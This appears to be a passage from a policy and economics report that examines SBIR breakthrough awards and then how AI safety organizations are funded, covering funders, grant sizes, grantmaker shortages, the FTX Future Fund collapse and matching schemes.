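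Under the *Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a firm can receive its award at once or as it reaches milestones, over no more than four years. The firm must match every dollar with new money, either from private investors or from government programs other than SBIR's first two phases. It also needs market research showing that its technology is an effective solution. For Department of Defense awards, a senior purchasing official must also commit to including the product in the department's budget plans, and at least 20% of the match must be new money from the department, or at least $6 million for a $30 million award.

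These conditions address a weakness of Phase II, which is that a firm can win an award even if no one plans to buy the result. If early grants produce more successful prototypes than later funders will support, a larger grant only delays the shortage of money. Requiring a buyer's commitment and funding from another source makes that shortage less likely.

Matching also affects which firms benefit. Suppose a factory costs $60 million and would be worth $45 million to investors and $80 million to society, including the investors. Investors won't pay for all of it, but they would pay half if the government paid the rest, and society would come out $20 million ahead. If the factory were worth $70 million to investors, they might have built it without help, and the award would save them $30 million. If it were worth $25 million to them, they would refuse to pay even half, and the firm would get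 nothing, however useful the factory was to everyone else. The law is meant to exclude firms that don't need help by requiring that the match be new money raised as a result of the award. Officials will find that hard to check, because a firm about to close an investment round has a strong incentive to wait for the award.

The awards also leave less money for other applicants. Agencies must fund them from their existing SBIR budgets, so more of the money goes to fewer firms, as the law firm Fox Rothschild's *Congress Revives SBIR/STTR Programs* points out. An agency whose required SBIR spending is above $100 million a year may spend up to 0.5% of its outside research budget on these awards. (The Congressional Research Service gives the limit as 0.5% of SBIR funds, which would be far less, but the law refers to the research budget.) Since SBIR gets 3.2% of that budget, breakthrough awards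 could take nearly a sixth of the program's money, or about $690 million a year at the 2022 level of spending. That would fund 23 awards of $30 million or roughly 4,600 Phase I awards of $150,000.

The existing evidence doesn't support that trade. SBIR's measurable effects on investment and revenue come from Phase I awards, which help new firms most, and new firms can't apply for a breakthrough award. The Phase II results give no reason to expect that a still larger grant will attract investors. At the Air Force, a military customer's interest seems to have been worth more than the extra $100,000 in a conventional award. If so, the purchasing commitment may be the most useful part of a breakthrough award, and the Department of Defense could offer that without the $30 million.

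But no study has tested grants of this size at this stage, and the case for them is stronger in some industries than in others. A standard Phase II award of $1 million or $2 million can pay for a software prototype but not for a factory, and a firm can't produce anything in a partly built factory. Most of the firms in Howell's data may not have reached the point where they need such a large sum all at once. When agencies choose which firms to fund, they may consider whether private investors neglect a technology, but the law lets them rely on other criteria, such as national security.

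Congress will have little evidence of whether these awards work when the authority for them expires in September 2031. Howell couldn't get a precise estimate from 919 Phase II applications, so nobody will get one from two dozen large awards a year. But the law requires agencies to record which awards are breakthrough awards and which firms go on to Phase III contracts, including subcontracts. Those records should at least show how many of the firms found a paying customer.

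## Who funds AI safety organizations, and in what sizes?

Grant-funded AI safety organizations get most of their money from a few very rich donors. One grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, supplied roughly 70% of what the main funders gave in 2025. Researchers have no applicant rankings like the ones Howell used to study SBIR, so the public evidence consists of totals, lists of grant recipients and the histories of a few organizations that grew. Mid-sized grants are common on those lists, but the lists don't show how many good organizations were refused one.

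AI safety organizations work mainly to reduce the risk that advanced AI causes severe harm, for example because people misuse it or it pursues goals nobody gave it. Some do technical research, some test AI models or work on policy, and others train people for these jobs. The smallest consist of one or two researchers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $258,000 for research led by one person, John Wentworth. Timaeus, a research nonprofit, received about $1.6 million for operating expenses from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they can't be trusted, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Resolution, a new organization for research on making AI systems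 pursue the goals people intend, has a single grant of $160 million.

### The main funders

Coefficient Giving mostly gives away the money of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Longview Philanthropy advises other rich donors on where to give. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit that makes grants and investments. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organizes grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Schmidt Sciences distributes money from Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and his wife, Wendy. Manifund runs a website where donors make mostly small grants in public. The Long-Term Future Fund pooled donations to support individuals and new projects.

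| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Plan or estimate for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $29 million | $14–28 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
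| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Perhaps $3 million | Closing |

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 to AI safety work, covering technical research, security and bringing new people into the field. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025, although its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) had warned in March that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. The 2025 total depends on what counts as AI safety. The 2025 grants listed on the website for its main AI fund and a related fund for global catastrophic risks add up to about $400 million.

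Several of the 2026 figures are guesses. The total on Longview's website rose by $177 million in the first half of the year, and the estimate doubles that, so it will be too high if a few large gifts came early. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes, and the estimate assumes about a quarter will go to AI safety. Macroscopic's $100 million may include some of its giving to animal welfare and democracy.

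The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures are easier to check. It recommended $34.3 million in 2025, well above the $10 million to $20 million it had expected, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts the share for AI at 86%. For 2026 the fund plans to distribute $20 million to $40 million, including $6 million to $12 million for separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. The remaining $14 million to $28 million is for the main round, which isn't restricted to AI.

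The Long-Term Future Fund is closing after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. Its managers think they can do more good with other work (*Closing the LTFF*). Up to three-quarters of the remaining money will go mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new scheme for sharing evaluations among donors, whose first round is expected to give out $15 million to $25 million. The rest will go to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which starts with about $1 million. Longview is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, so donors without the time to pick organizations themselves have lost two established funds in the same year.

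Adding up the funders' totals counts some money twice. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, runs a grant program with $12 million from Open Philanthropy (FAR.AI, *Grantmaking*), and Lightcone Commons draws on both Tallinn and Moskovitz. The funders' wealth may also rise and fall together. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends heavily on AI. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth clearly does. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, links the next wave of donations to stock market listings by AI companies, and Anthropic has since gone public. An organization with grants from three of these funders may therefore be less protected against a fall in AI companies' value than it seems.

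Governments and companies also pay for some of this work. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* lists three programs at the UK government's AI Security Institute: grants for "systemic" AI safety, a bounty program for new ways of testing AI models, and a program for academics. AI companies support the AI Safety Fund through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Programs like these seem designed to pay for particular research projects, which makes them buyers rather than builders in Overholser's terms.

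### What an average grant hides

Dividing each funder's total for 2025 by its number of grants gives these means:

- Coefficient Giving: about $1.8 million ($400 million over 226 grants)
- Survival and Flourishing Fund: $390,000 ($34.3 million over 88 grants)
- Schmidt Sciences: $370,000 ($10 million over 27 grants)
- Manifund: $26,000 ($6 million over 234 grants)

Few grants are close to the mean, so these figures don't show that an organization has to jump from $26,000 to nearly $400,000, and from there to almost $2 million. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the median grant was about $240,000, and eight grants of more than $1 million made up a third of the money.

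The mean for Coefficient Giving is probably also too high. Berger, its chief executive, writes in the 2025 letter that the technical AI safety team alone gave $157 million across more than 200 grants, a mean of less than $800,000. If the 226 grants on the website included all of those, the remaining two dozen or so would have averaged more than $9 million. The website probably leaves out many of the smaller grants.

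A large grant may also cover several years. FAR.AI's $28.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in September 2025, listed in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* (2026), is for three years, or about $9.6 million a year. One organization may also receive several grants in quick succession. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which researches AI policy, received $400,000 and $600,000 from Open Philanthropy in November 2024, then $441,613 and $2,995,207 the following February. These count as three medium-sized grants and one large one, or as a single commitment of $4.4 million if grants are grouped by recipient.

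### Counting grants by size

A rough count is possible from two public lists, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's for 2025 and a page of Open Philanthropy's recent AI grants. The Open Philanthropy grants are mostly from early 2025, and 24 of them show an amount.

| Size of grant | Survival and Flourishing Fund: grants | Share of its money | Open Philanthropy: grants | Share of its money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
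| Under $200,000 | 38 | 11% | 7 | 2% |
| $200,000 to $2 million | 49 | 83% | 12 | 32% |
| Over $2 million | 1 | 6% | 5 | 66% |

Neither list has a dip in the middle. Half or more of the grants on each are between $200,000 and $2 million, partly because that size class is so wide. As with firms in poor countries, the choice of size classes can change the result. If the middle class is split into $200,000 to $500,000, $500,000 to $1 million and $1 million to $2 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has 25, 17 and seven grants, a steady decline. Open Philanthropy has three, seven and two, with dips on both sides of the $500,000 to $1 million class. But its list has only 24 grants, so moving two or three of them would remove the dips, and the page covers a small part of a year in which Coefficient Giving made hundreds of grants.

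Grant size is also a poor guide to an organization's stage. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.02 million for a center at RAND, a large, decades-old research institute, and $1.13 million for Palisade Research, a much younger nonprofit. Some of the 38 small grants may also be only a fraction of what the organizations requested.

Each of the fund's twelve evaluators estimates how much good successive dollars would do at each applicant. Tallinn decides how far to defer to each evaluator, and software turns these judgments into grants. If the process works as intended, the last dollar granted to a large applicant should do about as much good, in the evaluators' opinion, as the last dollar granted to a small one. Mid-sized organizations therefore shouldn't be at a disadvantage within the round unless the evaluators misjudge them. They could still lose out earlier, because an applicant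 normally has to win a small advance grant before the evaluators consider it.

About $9.7 million of the $34.3 million was also in matching pledges, which pay out only when other donors give. GovAI's recommended $756,000 included $696,000 in matching pledges. An organization with no other donors could collect little of such a grant, but the published total would still include all of it.

### The sizes funders say they want

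Funders' own descriptions show which sizes they are willing to consider:

| Program | Stated size of grant | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | $5,000 to $200,000 | Closing |
| Transformative AI Fund | Usually under $150,000, rarely over $300,000 | Open |
| Open Philanthropy's technical call | $50,000 to $5 million | Closed April 2025 |
| Coefficient Giving's governance call | $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years | Closed January 2026 |

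In 2025, funders' grant sizes for technical research overlapped widely. A group that had outgrown the Long-Term Future Fund could apply to Open Philanthropy for any amount up to $5 million, although proposals to start a new organization faced a higher bar and a longer investigation.

Policy groups had less room, because the range in Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals: AI Governance* began where the Long-Term Future Fund's ended. That call has since closed, and according to the notice preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, staff will spend more of their time looking for gaps to fill. Suppose a policy group has used a first grant of $100,000 well and now needs $600,000 a year. In late 2025 it could have applied to the governance call. A year later it is too big for the Transformative AI Fund, and would have to persuade Tallinn's evaluators or Lightcone Commons, or hope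 that Coefficient Giving notices it. If money for AI safety has become scarcer at the middle stage, it has probably done so for groups like this one. But Coefficient Giving expects to give more to governance work in 2026, so the group may have a better chance than before if someone there already knows it.

*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that the AI safety field has too few organizations, that a first $25,000 often decides whether a pilot happens, and that many large funders don't make grants that small. The fund is raising money to make such grants, so it has an interest in this view. Coefficient Giving doesn't need to raise money for small grants, but it also wants more new organizations. In September 2026 it launched *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for founders of ambitious AI safety projects.

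### From a first grant to tens of millions

Epoch AI, which collects data on trends in AI, began as a small research group led by Jaime Sevilla. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — Research on Trends in Machine Learning* records an early grant of $42,000, made around 2022 through another nonprofit. Epoch received a further grant in April 2023, and Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* records a grant of $4.1 million over two years from Open Philanthropy in February 2025. In 2026 Coefficient Giving recommended another $68 million over three years.

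Epoch's yearly support may have roughly tripled, to about $23 million. Coefficient Giving describes the $68 million as more than double its support over the previous four years. If it was only slightly more than double, Epoch had been getting around $8 million a year on average. A threefold increase would also fit Epoch's plan to roughly triple its capacity. The last two grants alone suggest a larger jump, from about $2 million a year to $23 million. Either way, Epoch got through the middle stage mainly because its early funder kept giving and gave more each time, much as the Shell Foundation did with Husk.

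MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, has a similar history. It grew out of a side project by people connected to a Stanford student initiative that received $250,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2019. MATS had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. By March 2026, according to Coefficient Giving, it was running several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and had a few dozen full-time employees. The two public lists show only $660,000 and $289,000 for MATS, far too little to pay that many people. Most of its income must therefore come from grants that aren't on those lists, so the lists are not a reliable guide to an organization's budget.

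Resolution never went through a middle stage. Coefficient Giving gave it its first large grant because of its plans and its leader, the researcher Geoffrey Irving. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that $108 million is firm and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. This arrangement resembles the Shell Foundation's milestones on a far larger scale, but its conditions concern how much Resolution can use, not whether its research succeeds. Resolution has no other funder yet, but hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has results.

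Redwood, by contrast, already had a long record when it won its grant of more than $70 million. Stan puts the grant at $36 million, which may be the amount for one year. The grants to Resolution, Redwood and Epoch come to about $300 million, nearly as much as Coefficient Giving committed to the whole field in 2025, so the mean grant will be much larger in 2026 even if the typical organization gets no more than before.

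All four of these organizations found the money they needed, so as evidence their histories have the same weakness as those of Acumen's companies. A better test would be to follow everyone who got a first grant in a given year, such as 2022, including those who gave up. The Long-Term Future Fund's 820 grants would be a good place to start, although many went to individuals who never meant to found an organization.

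### Rejected applicants and private grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 49 grants of between $200,000 and $2 million don't show how short of money organizations are, because we don't know how many good ones asked for that much. The shortage would be small if 60 had asked and severe if 300 had. Funders have released little about the organizations they turn down. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* mentions more than 100 proposals for one round, but not how many were good. Coefficient Giving expects to keep rejecting many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets, and attributes this more to a shortage of staff time than of money. So some worthwhile projects go unfunded, but Coefficient Giving doesn't break them down by size or stage.

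The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives the most useful hint. It recommends grants beyond what Tallinn paid for, in the hope that other donors will make them. Evaluators had examined these projects and thought them worth more money. If the extra recommendations went mostly to mid-sized organizations, that would be some evidence of a funding gap, provided no other donor had already funded them. But the recommendations exclude applicants who never reached the evaluators.

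Private grants create the opposite error, because an organization that seems to have been left without money may have an unnamed donor. Longview and Macroscopic, which together gave about $90 million in 2025, have no public count of their grants for that year, and Coefficient Giving doesn't publish all of its own. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants, makes the funders' lists easier to combine, but it also relies on public sources. A group with no grants listed after its first may have closed for lack of money, finished its project, joined a larger organization or found a private donor.

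## Which mechanisms apply to AI safety organizations that live on grants?

Two mechanisms clearly apply to grant-funded AI safety organizations. Funders have too few people to investigate proposals, and a major funder can collapse suddenly, as one did within days in 2022. It is much less clear that either problem is worst in the middle stage. The evidence comes mostly from funders' accounts of their own work, and the last column of this table is largely inference.

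| Mechanism | Does it apply? | Strength of evidence | Worst in the middle stage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of investigating projects | Yes | Fairly good, but mostly from people recruiting grantmakers | Possibly, for groups that have outgrown a recent grant |
| Financing risk | Yes | Strong for 2022, indirect since then | Unknown |
| More early projects than later funders will support | Probably in 2022–23, less so in 2026 | Indirect | Unknown |
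| Funders waiting for each other | In part | Weak | Unknown |
| Funders knowing less than grantees | In part | Indirect | Probably not, since it continues as groups grow |
| Insistence on market returns | No | Strong | – |
| Customers too poor to pay | No | Strong | – |
| Waiting for proof of revenue | No | Strong | – |

### Money waiting for grantmakers

In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) that the field had too few people to give away the money available. He wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety within several years, but very few people could find and check projects for them. He expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to direct more than $30 million in the first year. If nobody took the job, he wrote, that money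 would usually go unspent for another year.

Muehlhauser was advertising jobs, so he had a reason to stress the shortage, but a former colleague gives a similar account. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) recalls that Coefficient Giving regularly rejected or left waiting proposals that were plausibly good enough, because nobody had time to evaluate them. He estimates, with low confidence, that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people investigate AI safety grants worldwide. If they give away $1 billion a year, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million. Hazell also had a reason to stress the shortage, because he wanted more people to become grantmakers.

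Evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund are also short of time. In the 2026 round, each was expected to spend about 30 hours on more than 200 applications, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz, one of the evaluators, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that he spent longer than that and still felt rushed. He also would have been happy to see his choices get vastly more money than the round had. The fund therefore seems to lack both money and evaluators' time, while Coefficient Giving mainly lacks time.

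A small grant takes nearly as long to investigate as a large one, so a shortage of grantmakers should most hurt groups that need small sums, unless another funder specializes in small grants. Coefficient Giving says it puts impact ahead of moving money, which should limit this effect. Lightcone Commons may strengthen the effect, because its evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct. They would receive $1,000 for a $50,000 grant and $100,000 for a $5 million one, which probably doesn't take 100 times as long to investigate.

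More grantmakers would not help if there were few good projects to find. Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), agreed that a lack of staff had held the team back. But when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

Coefficient Giving's shortage of time is also partly due to its own choices. Since closing its call for proposals, its governance team has spent more time planning new organizations and recruiting founders, which takes far more work per dollar than answering applications. This shift probably helps founders who don't yet have an organization more than it helps existing groups.

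### Five groups that could each use $10 million more

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, questioned Muehlhauser's account in a comment on the post, asking why good organizations were still short of money if it was waiting for grantmakers. He named five that he thought could each use another $10 million well, even by Coefficient Giving's standards: Palisade, MATS, Apollo and METR, which both test AI models, and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. He offered the list as a quick illustration, not a careful assessment. The total, $50 million, is about what one or two new grantmakers would direct in their first year.

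Alexander also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary evaluators, who direct millions of dollars after a month or two. If they choose well, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same, but otherwise the fund may be doing harm.

The fund's evaluators direct money much faster than Coefficient Giving's grantmakers. If each of the fund's twelve evaluators in 2025 had spent 30 hours on the round, they would have directed about $95,000 per hour of work. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker directs $30 million to $100 million a year, or $17,000 to $56,000 per hour over a working year of 1,800 hours. The real difference is smaller, because some evaluators work much longer than 30 hours and many already know the applicants.

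Muehlhauser replied that Coefficient Giving was happy to fund many of the same groups generously. But in some cases he knew things that made him doubt a group, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time would have made the same choice. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much a longer investigation improves decisions. Nobody seems to have checked this by comparing how the two funders' grants turned out.

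He also gave four reasons why a group that Coefficient Giving thinks well of might still need money. Only some of them describe a funding gap:

| Why the group still needs money | Does worthwhile work go unfunded? | Is the problem specific to the middle stage? |
|---|---|---|
| It wants several funders, and money from others is scarcer | Not if Coefficient Giving would pay for the work | No |
| It could use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's bar | Not in Coefficient Giving's judgment | No, if the same bar applies at every stage |
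| It can use more than it could when Coefficient Giving last funded it, and nobody has had time to look again | Yes, if the new plans meet the bar | Possibly |
| It is in the queue for a renewal or a larger grant | Yes, until someone gets to it | Possibly |

Suppose a group wins a two-year, $1 million grant to employ three researchers. The work goes well, and after six months it could make good use of ten. If its funder doesn't reconsider the amount until the grant is due for renewal, the group stays too small for another 18 months. A brand-new group can't have this problem, and a large one can more easily pay for a few extra hires from its existing budget. This delay is probably the best candidate for a middle-stage funding gap in AI safety. But Muehlhauser didn't say how many groups were waiting or how large they were, and new applicants may wait just as long.

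He also suggested that Coefficient Giving might have just approved a huge grant for one of the groups and Alexander hadn't heard about it. In that case, the only problem would be that the news was slow to spread.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Most of the FTX Future Fund's money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund started in February 2022 and aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year on AI safety and other work meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million (Howcroft, 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*). FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11. The fund's staff resigned the same day and warned grantees that they probably wouldn't get the money they were still owed.

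Korbinian Kettnaker had just begun a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge, relying on a $158,000 grant that never arrived. His college gave him until the end of January to find other money, and he left on February 1. His case illustrates financing risk rather than ordinary rejection, because his funding fell through without any change in his research.

Grantees that had already received their money were also at risk, because the bankrupt FTX could try to recover it for its creditors. Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that housed many effective altruism projects, agreed to pay back $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022. crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety* reports that FTX also sought a court's permission to demand records of the $6.5 million it had given to the center. A group that has to repay a grant it has already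 spent may be worse off than if it had never received the grant.

Open Philanthropy was the obvious replacement, but its own assets fell by about half during 2022, partly because Meta's share price dropped (Berger, 2024, *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*). It paused most new commitments to AI safety, pandemic prevention and the effective altruism community while it worked out what it could afford. Staff ranked nearly all the grants they had made in these areas over the previous 18 months (Karnofsky, 2023, *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*). About 40% of the money had gone to grants that would clearly meet the new bar, and another 30% to grants that would meet it under certain conditions. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55% would qualify. He thought the rest of the money now had better uses, not that those grants had been bad.

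Open Philanthropy also invited applications from the Future Fund's grantees. It judged these applications by the same standard as others, though it gave some weight to continuity. It warned that it might turn down a sizable fraction of them. It recommended a total of $753,162 for individuals who had to change careers.

Berger's account includes a way to estimate how much the collapse mattered. Where it lacks clear data, Open Philanthropy assumes that the benefit of spending *M* dollars in a field grows with the logarithm of *M*:

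benefit = *k* × ln(*M*), so the next dollar adds *k*/*M*

If *M* falls by half, the next dollar does twice as much good. Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to give tens of billions of dollars eventually, and the fund's collapse more than halved Open Philanthropy's forecast of future funding for work on global catastrophes. By this reasoning, an extra dollar became more than twice as valuable. The formula is an assumption. It also applies to the field as a whole, so it can't show which stage was affected most.

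One funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, moved in the opposite direction. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* reports grants of $10 million in the second half of 2022 and $21 million in the first half of 2023, the second figure being about twice what the fund had planned for that round. The money must have helped some groups, but it was small compared with what the Future Fund had meant to spend.

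The collapse hit recipients at very different stages. Howcroft spoke to students with their first grants, and to a lawyer who had heard from about a dozen recipients of grants between $100,000 and $2 million. A study could compare grantees the fund had already paid with similar grantees who were still waiting, since payment timing probably depended little on project quality. Demands for repayment would complicate the comparison, and nobody seems to have published such a study.

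### Depending on one funder

Suppose a group has one funder, who has a 90% chance of renewing its grant each year regardless of how well the group does. The group then has a 59% chance of getting through five renewals. If a second funder were 90% likely to step in whenever the first one left, that chance would rise to 95%. But this assumes that the two funders' troubles are unrelated, and in 2022 the Future Fund closed and Open Philanthropy lost half its assets.

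Coefficient Giving now supplies most of the money from the main funders, so many groups are probably closer to the first case than the second. Berger explained in 2024 that his organization only recommends grants, and that Moskovitz and Tuna, who provide most of the money, would be more involved in some decisions than they had recently been. A group can therefore lose its income because these two people change their minds about its field, as well as because share prices fall.

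The Future Fund probably also left behind more early projects than later funders would support. It paid for a burst of new work in early 2022, and within months those projects were applying to a funder that had just raised its standards. This resembles the valley of death that Ford and colleagues attribute to subsidized early research, although here the later funders had less money rather than different goals. Later funders have far more money in 2026, so the problem is smaller, but projects that start in 2026 could face the same shortage if AI companies' shares fell sharply.

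### Funders who wait for each other

A group that several funders like can still end up with no funding, because funders might hold back for two opposite reasons. A funder may fear that nobody else will give and that its own grant would be too small to achieve anything, or it may hope that someone else will pay so that it can save its money for other projects.

The first problem should be less serious in AI safety than in many other fields, because Coefficient Giving can pay for almost any project alone, as it did with Resolution. The problem matters more for groups that Coefficient Giving won't fully fund.

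Since 2025 Jaan Tallinn has made part of his giving depend on how much applicants raise from other donors. An applicant can propose that he add between 25 cents and $4 to each dollar it raises elsewhere. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* gives the example of an institute that asks for $35,000 outright, plus $2 per dollar on up to $50,000 in outside gifts. If the recommendation is $100,000, the other $65,000 depends on the match. The institute gets only $35,000 if it raises nothing, but if it raises $32,500 it receives the full match and has $132,500 in total.

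Matching helps when other donors have been waiting for Tallinn, because a $1,000 gift now brings the institute $3,000. The program also aims to let other donors partly decide how much a group receives. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives extra weight to applicants who accept a match, so it may favor groups that already have other supporters. It will also match a gift that a donor promised before the match existed, as long as the money arrives afterward. A group could thus claim the match with a grant it was going to get anyway, although it can choose to exclude a regular donor. The fund is continuing the program in 2026.

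Lightcone Commons tackles the second problem by having funders who like the same group split the cost, so each has less to gain within a round from waiting for someone else to pay. Mowshowitz, an evaluator for the scheme, acknowledges that participants could still game it somewhat but thinks others would notice. He also expects poor coordination to be one of new donors' problems. Neither program's existence shows how often a good AI safety group has gone without money because its funders were waiting for each other.

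### Results that outsiders can't check

An energy startup that gets past the prototype stage eventually has sales that investors can look up. An AI safety group may be trying to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and nobody can observe how much that risk has fallen. Karnofsky had made and seen several estimates of the value per dollar of such grants, but didn't trust any of them enough to change his decisions. Hazell says many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to describe publicly.

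Even countable results may be hard to interpret. Hazell notes that MATS reports more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. But MATS accepts only 4% to 7% of applicants, and people that strong might have found such jobs without it. Tracking the applicants it narrowly rejected would show how much difference the program makes.

This problem probably eases mainly as a funder gets to know a group, rather than as the group grows, so it is unlikely to be worst in the middle stage. Coefficient Giving may understand a group well after supporting it for five years, but a new donor still has to get to know it from scratch, however large it has become.

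That donor may also draw the wrong conclusion from a group's unmet needs. Muehlhauser's four reasons are mostly harmless, but an outsider can't tell whether one of them applies or Coefficient Giving has learned something bad about the group. A good group waiting in the queue might therefore look weak. This is an inference, and nobody has shown that it costs groups money.

Funders might help by publishing their judgments. When Karnofsky described his ranking in 2023, a commenter asked Open Philanthropy to release it so that other donors could fill the gaps. Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities and Oliver Habryka of Lightcone offered to make their own organizations' rankings public. Another commenter objected that readers would mistake a judgment about one grant for a judgment about a whole organization.

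### Profits, poor customers and revenue

Several explanations for the pioneer gap don't fit AI safety organizations that live on grants. Some assume that funders need a market return, but grantmakers don't. Private investors don't pay for this work because they can capture little of its value, but that doesn't explain why donors would neglect one stage of it.

Many of the people who would benefit from safer AI are rich, but a group that makes AI safer can't withhold the benefit from those who don't pay. Higher incomes among beneficiaries would therefore do little to solve its money problems, though they would help a company like Husk.

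Funders aren't waiting for proof of revenue either. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after their first conversation. The money is for setting up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Funders may well wait for other kinds of proof, such as good research or a trusted leader, but nobody expects these groups to become profitable.

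This also means that most of them will never reach what Overholser calls take-off, when buyers cover all the costs and the builders can leave. To get through the middle stage, a grant-funded group has to find funders who will keep renewing large grants, and the original funder may have to remain one of them.

### Is money what limits growth?

Coefficient Giving says the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. Muehlhauser wrote that dozens of new projects were needed, including a credible scorecard for AI companies and more auditors of AI systems, but that good applications hadn't come in for many of the most important gaps. If so, the worst shortage is of founders, and it comes before the first grant.

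An organization may struggle to hire because it has too little money. Suppose it can't hire a good researcher for $200,000 a year but could for $400,000. Its director might say that there aren't enough researchers, even though a larger grant would solve the problem. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for more computing power and for the higher salaries they need to compete for talent. Gugelev and Stern, by contrast, describe hostility to overhead among US funders.

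Experienced managers are harder to hire quickly. Coefficient Giving has this problem too. Muehlhauser said that people straight out of university had done well there as grantmakers, but that the organization needed more managers before it could hire many more of them. A research group that wants to grow from 10 people to 50 probably faces the same limit. Coefficient Giving argues that money now is worth more to groups than money in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. If that is right, a funding delay in the middle stage harms a group even when the money eventually arrives.

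Some groups should stay small, and Coefficient Giving says that not every organization or idea should grow. In a 2023 exercise, Open Philanthropy sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately, because the first $1 million might do much more good than the next. Suppose the first $1 million to a small research team does 10 units of good, the second does four, and the same money would do six elsewhere. The team should then get $1 million. It could use more, but this isn't a funding gap, because the second $1 million would do more good elsewhere.

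The best evidence against a gap is that Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it rates most highly to propose bigger plans, as it did with Redwood and Epoch. In 2026 alone, it has made more grants of over $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks than in all earlier years combined. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. These changes came partly from a project in the spring of 2026, so the queue Muehlhauser described in May might be shorter now, although staff time is still the main limit.

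A middle-stage gap therefore looks unlikely in 2026 for groups that Coefficient Giving strongly believes in, though their funding may be delayed. But a group it likes somewhat less, or whose approach it thinks is mistaken, has to raise its next $1 million from much smaller funders. If Coefficient Giving has judged the group correctly, the money is going where it does more good. If not, the group will struggle because one funder made a mistake, which would probably be true at any stage.

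## Which mechanisms apply to AI safety companies that sell something?

Some AI safety organizations depend less on donors because they sell something. The best-known ones raised money quickly after their first successes, so the valley of death describes them poorly. Low appropriability fits better, because AI developers and other businesses will pay for work that protects them but have less reason to pay for work that mostly protects the public.

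Some of these companies sell evaluations, which test what an AI model can do or tends to do. Others sell audits of whether a developer keeps its safety promises, tools for interpretability (the study of how a model works internally), or protection against hackers and misbehaving AI agents.

### From founding to large investments

Goodfire, which makes interpretability tools, was founded in June 2024 and raised a $7 million seed round that August, according to Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire*. In April 2025 it raised another $50 million from investors including the AI developer Anthropic, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* reports that it raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

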